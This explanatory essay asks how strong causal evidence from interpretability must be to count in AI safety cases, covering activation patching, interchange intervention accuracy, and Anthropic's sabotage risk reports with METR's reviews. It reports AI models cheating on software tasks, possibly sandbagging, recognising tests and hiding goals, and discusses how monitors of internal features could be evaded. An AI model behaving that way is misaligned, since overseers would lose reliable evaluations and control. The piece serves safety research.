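# How much causal fidelity an interpretability claim needs before it counts in an AI safety case

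## Safety cases, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers propose a mechanism for some behaviour, then test it by changing the model's internal values and observing the output. The test usually produces a score for causal fidelity, which is how well the proposed mechanism predicts the effects of such changes. People who assess AI systems for safety would like to use these scores as evidence, but it is hard to know how high a score must be, and on which test, to support a particular safety claim.

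*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that a circuit explains 87% of a small language model's behaviour on a harmless grammar task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out the behaviour. The paper does not propose basing a release decision on this figure. Much more would be at stake if a safety audit reported the same figure and a developer had to decide whether to release the model. The developer could not tell from the figure alone whether the auditors had found nearly the whole mechanism and the rest was noise, or whether they had found one mechanism of several and the remaining 13% included the dangerous part of the behaviour.

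### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. A safety case consists of a top-level claim, an argument for that claim, and evidence for the argument's premises. The developer normally writes it, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. The claim can be numerical. In one illustration from Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues link their spread to accidents between the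 1960s and the 1980s, after which engineers doubted that following design rules was enough. Critics say that a weak safety case gives false assurance, which assurance engineers call "paper safety". Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

People are tempted to skip the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues object to one published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. It is easy to make the same mistake with a circuit score. If a safety case uses "the circuit scores 87%" as evidence for the claim "the model will not do this in deployment", it must also include an argument for why 87% is enough.

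Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that every safety argument contains simplifications that are strictly false, and that reviewers should find them and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. A circuit is one such simplification because it leaves out most of the model, and whether it is true enough depends on how someone intends to use it.

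### Presence claims and absence claims

A presence claim is the claim that a model implements a given mechanism. For example, an auditor might claim that a model refuses requests for help with weapons through one identified mechanism. This matters for safety because refusal is a safeguard, and a developer who knew how it worked might be able to predict which attacks would disable it.

An absence claim is the claim that a model lacks a given mechanism, or does not use it in stated conditions. The top-level claim in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is similar. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind set out to show that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans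 and situational awareness (roughly, a working knowledge of the system's own circumstances), and that the model fell short of what was needed. Its evidence was the model's behaviour on proxy tasks. An interpretability version of the claim would be that the model has no mechanism for covert scheming, or does not use it during ordinary work.

One success in a behavioural test shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed. It also warns that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. An explanation that captures most of a mechanism may be good enough for many claims that a capability is present, but incompleteness is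 a more serious problem for claims of absence, because the mechanism for the supposedly absent capability could be in the part that the explanation leaves out.

### What researchers can read and change inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes on a particular input are its activations. (Its weights, which training has fixed, stay the same from one input to the next.) Each layer adds something to a token's list and does not overwrite it, so that researchers speak of a residual stream running through the model:

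$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP term comes from a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Because the contributions are added, a researcher can remove one head's term and leave the rest of that sum unchanged, though later layers then compute on a different total.

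Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually directions, that correspond to something a person can name. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers commonly find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. The rebuilding loses information, so a claim about these features is partly a claim about an approximation of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites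 a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the model's activations, such as whether the user's request is harmful. In steering, the researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations and checks whether the output shifts.

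Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. A third method substitutes the component's output on a different input.

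Activation patching is that kind of substitution, and *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. A second run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, except that at one layer and one token position the researcher pastes in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two answers. The size of the effect is a subtraction. Where $M$ is some measure of the output, $x$ the input and $S$ the component,

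$$\text{effect}(S, x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

Researchers also call the operation an interchange intervention when the replacement value comes from another input, particularly if they have already specified an algorithm that predicts the new output.

The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), pasting an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting from a corrupted run into a working one tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The results can differ when two heads can each do the same job alone, because restoring either head brings the behaviour back but removing only one changes nothing.

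The choice of prompts also affects which components patching finds. Sharkey and colleagues point out that patching between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" identifies the components responsible for the difference between the answers, but not those responsible for what the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation

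*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. Suppose a probe on one layer's activations predicts with high accuracy whether the model will refuse. The auditor may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer could encode a different concept, such as an alarming tone, that affects both the activations under the probe and the refusal itself. The probe would then score well even though the signal it reads plays no part in the decision. A safety monitor built on the probe could fail as soon as an attacker found a way to break the correlation between that signal and refusal.

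If the auditor changes the activations at that layer and the model's refusal rate also changes, the common-cause explanation no longer accounts for the result, because the auditor set the value directly and left the earlier layers alone. This supports a stronger but still narrow conclusion, that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues state explicitly that the experiment does not show this to be *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

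A null result is even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues note that if researchers erase some information from the activations and the behaviour survives, the model may still have been using that information, because another pathway can carry a copy. Auditors will constantly face this problem when they want to claim that a model lacks something.

### The Mary and John task

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their task was indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

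A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads implements it. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn later heads' attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. This is a presence claim in miniature. (The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, because it counts each head separately at every token position. As a plain share of the 144 heads it is 18%. Percentages in this field need reading with care.)

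The measure of behaviour is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model assigns to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means the model ranks Mary above John. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. In a sentence with that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. Researchers favor this measure because components' contributions roughly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it for detecting components that push against the right answer, which GPT-2 Small has.

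The measure compares only the two names. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on the same task, puts its accuracy at roughly 80%. The figures need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name outscored the wrong one, even if a third word outscored both. But "87% of the behaviour" therefore depends on how the researchers defined the behaviour before they examined the model's internals.

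Knowing the algorithm let Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model predicted John over Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original test set is the sort of evidence a mechanism should provide for a safety case. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

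None of this is dangerous behaviour, and GPT-2 Small is orders of magnitude smaller than current models. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has picked tasks because they are easy to study, which makes the general problem look easier than it is. That is a good reason to be wary of extrapolating the successes, but the difficulties probably carry over better. If a score is hard to interpret when the answer is one word and the algorithm has three steps, it is unlikely to be easier to interpret for deception.

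Three scores do most of the work in claims about mechanisms like this one:

- **Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)** is the share of interchange interventions after which the model gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts.
- **A faithfulness score** is how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when researchers ablate everything outside it; the 87% is a score of this type.
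- **Completeness** is whether the circuit includes every component the model uses for the behaviour, including backups that take over only when other components fail.

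## How developers use interpretability evidence today

Anthropic has published two reports on the risk that its Claude models commit sabotage. Both discuss evidence from model internals, but neither sets a minimum for that evidence on any of these three scores. Anthropic's researchers weighed the evidence informally and mostly treated it as corroborating, meaning it raised their confidence in a conclusion they also had other reasons to accept. Evidence is load-bearing, by contrast, if the safety argument fails without it.

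Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used only behavioural evidence. OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026, and by November it had embedded outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic's documents are worth following closely because its staff recorded both what they hoped to do with interpretability and what they then did.

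### A safety case built on monitoring features

The hope that interpretability can support a safety case is clearest in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), written at Anthropic. ASL-4 is a level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models that could be more dangerous. A model at this level might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on its own. Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and conceded that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". One of the three relies on mechanistic interpretability.

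In that sketch, the developer looks for "features of high concern", such as a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitors them whenever the model runs, inside or outside the company. If these features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. For example, lying is acceptable when the model is playing a dishonest car salesman.

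The rule is simple, but it has to support Grosse's very strong claim that the model would be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without setting off the monitor. This implies that if the features stay inactive, no sabotage is under way, which holds only if the model needs those particular features to commit sabotage.

Much of the evidence would come from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The researchers ablate a feature in a model organism that commits sabotage, and if the sabotage stops, they conclude that the feature was causing it. Grosse also proposed a contest in which a red team tries to build a model organism that can misbehave in a specific context without the tests catching it.

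Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find these features in the first place. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur on some of its training inputs. But a feature of high concern must almost never occur in ordinary use, since otherwise the developer would already have withdrawn the model. The researchers therefore have to look outside ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill went through the options:

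- They could learn the features on the base model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the finished one.
- They could learn them from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write itself.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly, although no developer wants a model that will attempt a catastrophe on request.
- They could perturb the model's activations until it misbehaves.

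All of these require that a feature researchers found under artificial conditions also activates when the deployed model misbehaves of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would find it difficult to gather enough to be highly confident. Realistic model organisms would help. Making one by poisoning a model's training data seems feasible, but making a realistic schemer is much harder. A developer could instead wait for the first model that really schemes and study it, which Goldowsky-Dill called risky.

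Grosse agreed that finding the features was an open problem and did not claim that anyone would solve it. Grosse wrote that no individual feature might be a good enough sign of malign behaviour, in which case the developer could monitor circuits or use a rule that combines features. For example, the alarm might sound when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This rule would cut false alarms, but it could miss a real plan that the model represents partly as fiction. A developer that monitors circuits needs to know how much of the mechanism each circuit leaves out, which faithfulness and completeness are supposed to measure.

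Another critic accepted that researchers might find some of the right features but doubted what could be inferred from them. If ablating a feature stops a model organism from committing sabotage, that is evidence that the feature contributes to sabotage in that model, but not strong evidence that sabotage is impossible without it. An unknown combination of features might produce the same behaviour, the autoencoder might have missed a relevant feature, or the mechanism might not be a set of features at all. The critic expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, since a more capable model can presumably find more ways to do the same damage.

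One reply to this critic put a number on the disagreement. If a single feature proved necessary for misbehaviour in every case, across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it without much searching on those same cases, then the replier would be more than about 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. Suppose the monitor does catch 80% of attempts, and the developer shuts the model down whenever it does. A fifth of the attempts get through, so the risk falls by a factor of

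$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

The person who replied doubted that researchers would find such a feature, worried about false alarms, and suggested that the model organisms might coordinate to route their misbehaviour through one feature as a decoy.

A fivefold reduction in risk would be valuable, but it is much weaker than Grosse's claim that sabotage cannot happen without an alarm. The 80% is also a guess about an experiment that nobody in the exchange had run. The critic seems right that ablating known features in model organisms cannot resolve the doubt, which is about features that are not on the list.

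Grosse's argument also depends on the model being unable to deliberately suppress the monitored features. Grosse thought that a model could not plausibly learn to manipulate its own activations without some feedback signal, but admitted having no clear idea how to justify this in a real safety case. One reader suggested a harmless test. Researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and then check whether larger models are getting better at this.

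### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already deployed. Anthropic presented it as practice for when its policy would require such a document. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

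Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team originally planned to make three largely independent arguments, or pillars. Evidence about capability would show that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage. Evidence about alignment, perhaps including interpretability, would show that it did not intend to. Evidence about control would show that the company would notice an attempt and step in before much harm was done. Independence makes such a plan attractive because if each pillar had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

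According to Bowman, none of the arguments from capability, alignment or control was sufficient on its own. The capability argument had become dubious for simple forms of sabotage, because current models can do considerable harm if nobody is watching. The alignment argument almost worked: Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character. The control argument fell short because neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the necessary infrastructure.

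The team replaced the pillars with nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety experiments. It then defended a few dozen small claims and wrote a separate argument for each pathway about how those claims fitted together. This was probably a more honest way to describe the evidence, but it made it harder to say how good any one piece of evidence had to be. If a pillar had depended on interpretability, a reviewer could have asked whether the interpretability evidence was strong enough to support it. With dozens of claims and no formula for combining them, there is no obvious place to set a minimum score.

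In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had not used interpretability or other internals-based tools "in any significant way". It based its claim that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals on well over a dozen behavioural evaluations and red-teaming techniques, hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model, and monitoring of its use. The claim therefore neither depended on internal evidence nor drew significant support from it. Anthropic hoped that later assessments would use more internal evidence, and expected it to give firmer assurance that models were not deliberately undermining their evaluations.

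Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4 really was unreliable at long tasks and was not sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. One reason was that earlier Claude models had also been unreliable and had improved gradually. A sudden jump to high ability, together with the skill to hide it, therefore seemed unlikely. If Anthropic had not already deployed similar models, it would have hoped to "rely somewhat more on model-internals-based evidence". Interpretability would then partly substitute for a track record. A developer would need it most for a model unlike any it had deployed before, although the developer's experience with the interpretability tools would come from older models.

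Bowman avoided calling the document a "safety case" because in other industries the term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on how often things fail. Bowman and colleagues added that they were describing the level of risk they believed already existed, not arguing that the company had achieved a pre-determined level. A reviewer can still check whether that description is right, but has no starting point for setting an evidence threshold. If a developer commits in advance to a maximum risk, a reviewer can work backwards from it to determine how reliable each piece of evidence has to be.

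METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unredacted material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low, but one of its criticisms is that the relative importance of the different sources of evidence was unclear. METR wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue.

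METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that the model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not carry out a complex deception without reasoning about it in writing, where monitors would see it. METR replied that hiding a misaligned goal might not take much thought. Training could have made it something like an instinct, particularly if training had also discouraged the model from writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that it might not have been. Monitors that read the model's text would miss unwritten reasoning, so researchers would have to look for it in the activations. The pilot report included no evidence from the model's internals on this question.

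### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, interpretability researchers at Anthropic had spent "several person-weeks" on open-ended investigation, according to the company's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. They worked partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that such work would uncover a coherent misaligned goal if the goal was active in many different contexts. It did not think it likely that the researchers would catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

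This is a sensible way to limit an absence claim. A model with a coherent goal pursues it across most of its work, so the goal should be active in many of the contexts researchers examine. But context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, such as when the model meets a trigger that someone planted in its training data. If researchers never run the model on the trigger, the mechanism may do nothing they can observe. Anthropic therefore assumed in the rest of the report that Opus 4.6 might have rare, undiscovered forms of misalignment, and relied on monitoring and other safeguards to contain them.

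The word "likely" is harder to assess because Anthropic attached no probability to it and did not derive it from a fidelity score. The company's trials on model organisms offer some indirect support, but they mostly used weaker models and tested the interpretability tools together with the rest of the audit. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them, and compared its position to that of neuroscientists, who cannot yet rule out deception in humans either. It looked instead for several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion.

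The investigation supported two of the report's four main claims: that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Anthropic called its alignment findings load-bearing for most pathways to catastrophe. But those findings also included simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing, and the company's overall assessment does not weigh the interpretability work separately. The interpretability work seems to have corroborated the other findings, which together were load-bearing. Readers cannot tell how much the risk estimate would have changed if the interpretability researchers had found nothing useful.

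Anthropic also used interpretability, perhaps more importantly, to address what it considered the biggest challenge for its alignment assessment: a model might behave well only because it recognised a test. The researchers steered the model's activations to inhibit features that could lead it to believe it was being tested. They ran most of the evaluations they relied on both with and without this steering.

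Here a claim about the model's internals affects how strong the behavioural evidence is. If the steering removes the model's belief that it is in a test and the model still behaves well, its good behaviour probably did not depend on recognising the test. But if the model also represents that belief in a way the steering leaves intact, the researchers could see the same result, and it would be much weaker evidence. To tell these cases apart, they would need to know how completely the steering suppresses the belief, which is a question about causal fidelity. Anthropic's account of the method gives no figure for this.

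Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for capabilities. In one evaluation the model speeds up a piece of code, and a 300-fold speedup counts as equivalent to 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a novel set of supporting tools. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not meet its threshold for autonomous AI research. It based this mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after someone followed up with them. A numerical threshold does not settle much if the developer can rely on a different kind of evidence once the model has passed it, and this would also apply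 to a threshold for circuit faithfulness.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with the alignment assessment. It marked itself "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide misaligned goals, the claim that the interpretability investigation was meant to help support. METR expected that the model could recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and thought reviewers could learn little from the results unless Anthropic also studied how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. It did not comment separately on the interpretability work.

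METR also pointed out that the assessment had missed some misbehaviour. On one set of long software tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, likely more than double its predecessor's rate, although METR cautioned that the comparison was not rigorous. This suggests that the assessment can miss misbehaviour, though it is only weak evidence of a dangerous goal.

The consequences were greatest where Anthropic relied most on the model's apparent lack of bad intentions. The company rated this as a strong mitigating factor for three pathways: widespread underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. It rated monitoring as weak for the first and last. METR singled out the same three pathways because it considered the alignment assessment not sensitive enough to give strong assurance about them.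 If safety cases come to depend on internal evidence anywhere, it would plausibly be for these pathways, where there is less else to rely on.

One of METR's minor criticisms is that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that it had a dangerous goal. It would be odd to demand a precise figure for circuit faithfulness when Anthropic did not state how many bad actions would refute its argument, since bad actions are much easier to count than mechanisms.

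METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether to release a model for the first time lacks that kind of evidence. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, an arrangement METR said it wanted to end.

### The Mythos models and the white-box scores

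Anthropic expanded its work on model internals for Claude Mythos Preview, and described that work in its April *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of the new model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the analyses, gives an example of the model finding and exploiting a trick that it called "sneaky". As it did so, features that the researchers had labelled "rootkit/backdoor" and "software vulnerabilities" became active. The summary also reports that in about 6.5% of audit turns, the model internally treated the scenario as a safety evaluation without saying so.

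A behavioural test could not have produced that second finding, since the model gave no outward sign. The summary lists several limits. The researchers studied various early versions of the model, which may not be representative of the final one. Some explanations came from a tool that puts activations into words and may invent specific details. The sparse autoencoders may also have been too small to capture every relevant feature. This last limit matters little for the "sneaky" trick, because the researchers could compare the active features with what the model was doing. It would seriously weaken an argument that a model is safe because no alarming feature was active, and critics raised the same objection to Grosse's monitor.

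Anthropic's risk estimates rose during the same period. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". When it later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The reason, given in its August 2026 risk report, was greater uncertainty after Anthropic learned of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence was behavioural, and Anthropic did not attribute the change to anything researchers had found inside the models.

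In November 2026, Anthropic used a judge to score transcripts from 1 to 10 for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, based on what readouts of the model's internals showed. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for earlier models.

The cutoff of 6 determines which transcripts to count. It is not a fidelity threshold, and it does not set the share of transcripts that would be too high for release. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy or circuit faithfulness, the score does not involve an intervention. The judge only decides whether a readout and a choice appear to be connected. That connection could be mistaken even if the readout is accurate, as with the refusal probe.

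A related published criticism of the system card is that Anthropic does not measure how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. This criticism seems right, because the share of transcripts in which a model notices that it is probably in a test, here 43%, does not show whether noticing changed its behaviour. If the model would have done exactly the same thing anyway, the figure is little cause for concern. If it behaved well because it noticed, those transcripts provide very little evidence about what it would do in deployment. Anthropic had already used a method that could help to distinguish these cases when it ran the Opus 4.6 evaluations with and without steering, although the comparison would be only as good as the steering.

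## Interchange intervention accuracy and what a partial score means

To compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers first guess which algorithm the network uses. They write this guess as a short program with named intermediate results and say where in the network each result should be. Then they change the same intermediate result in the program and in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree after every such change, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers could then use the program to predict what the network does both in ordinary use and when its internals are disturbed.

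### The definition and a worked example

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as an equation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ the alignment map, which translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. For every input $x$, and every intervention that sets some internal values $I$ to $i$,

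$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

The researcher must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then carry it out on the algorithm.

Most arbitrary settings of a network's activations don't correspond to any state of the proposed algorithm, so researchers use interchange interventions, which replace activations from one input with those the network produces on another. Running the algorithm on the second input determines which value the new activations should represent.

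Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes $(a+b)+c$. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, $P = a+b$, and outputs $P + c$.

1. Pick a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Left alone, the network answers 6 and 15.
2. Make the swap in the algorithm. On the source, $P$ is 9. With that value in place of the base's own 3, the output is $9 + 3 = 12$.
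3. Make the same swap in the network, by patching the source's activations into the base run at the site that is supposed to hold $P$.
4. Count a success if the network answers 12.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs $(b, s)$, IIA is the share of successes:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,s) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\right]$$

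The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that IIA is ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. IIA therefore measures something beyond accuracy only on pairs whose inputs differ, and the score is an average over whichever pairs the researcher chose.

An output of 6 would mean that the site makes no difference on this pair, and 15 would mean that it carries the whole sum. The correct output, 12, does not by itself show that the site holds $a+b$. The swap would also give $1 + 11 = 12$ if the network computed $a + (b+c)$ and the site held $b+c$, or $10 + 2 = 12$ if the site held $a+c$. The three algorithms agree because each source number is three more than the base number in the same place. With (3, 6, 9) as the source, they predict 12, 16 and 14, so the test can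 tell them apart. An auditor who used only pairs in which all three numbers differ by the same amount could report an IIA of 100% for an algorithm the network does not use.

### Distributed alignment search

The test also depends on finding the right site. Geiger, Wu and colleagues use a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true to show how this can go wrong. The network has two hidden units and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The algorithm's two variables are the two inputs, and the obvious alignment matches each variable to one hidden unit.

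On the input (false, true), the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. On (true, true), the first unit holds 0.60. If the first unit stood for the first input, pasting 0.60 into it during the (false, true) run should change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8, so the answer stays "false". The network does keep its two inputs separate, but its weights have rotated them by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. When the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps one coordinate and undoes the rotation, every swap gives the predicted answer.

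In a large network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. The researcher freezes the network and the algorithm and starts with a random rotation of the activations at one layer. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the base's and the source's activations, copies a fixed number of coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to make the output the algorithm predicts more likely. The copied coordinates span a subspace, which is the proposed location of the variable.

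Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, "equal" or "unequal". DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. A search through groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. (Both figures come from the data on which the researchers fitted the alignment.)

They also found a perfect score that was easy to misread. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace at one layer scored 100% when tested as the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further search split that subspace into parts that each stored the identity of a word, with IIA of up to 98%. The subspace apparently held the two words, and a later layer could work out the relation from them.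 The perfect score therefore supported the claim that swapping this subspace had the effect of swapping the relation, but the model had not stored the relation itself there.

A search this flexible can also raise IIA in a large untrained network, so a score needs checks beyond the search that produced it.

### Alpaca and the price brackets

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply DAS to a general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Alpaca's task was to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. For example, if the range was $1.30 to $8.55, the correct answer was yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

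Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The first stores whether the amount is above the lower bound. The second also stores, as a separate variable, whether the amount is below the upper bound. The third computes the midpoint of the bracket and the amount's distance from it, and the fourth stores the whole bracket as a single variable. They used a version of DAS that also learns the size of each subspace, searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and kept the best of three runs.

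The lower-bound algorithm reached an IIA of 0.90 and the version with both bounds reached 0.86. The midpoint and whole-bracket algorithms peaked at 0.70 and 0.72. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by implementing the version with both bounds, which uses two true-or-false variables. The lower-bound algorithm scored higher, but it doesn't explain how Alpaca handles the upper bound.

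The study's best evidence arguably comes from tests in which the researchers changed the task. They learned an alignment for the lower-bound algorithm on one price bracket and tested it on another, where IIA was 0.95. For the algorithm with both bounds, IIA stayed at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". An alignment that only exploited quirks of the original prompts would probably have done worse.

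### Why a raw score needs a floor

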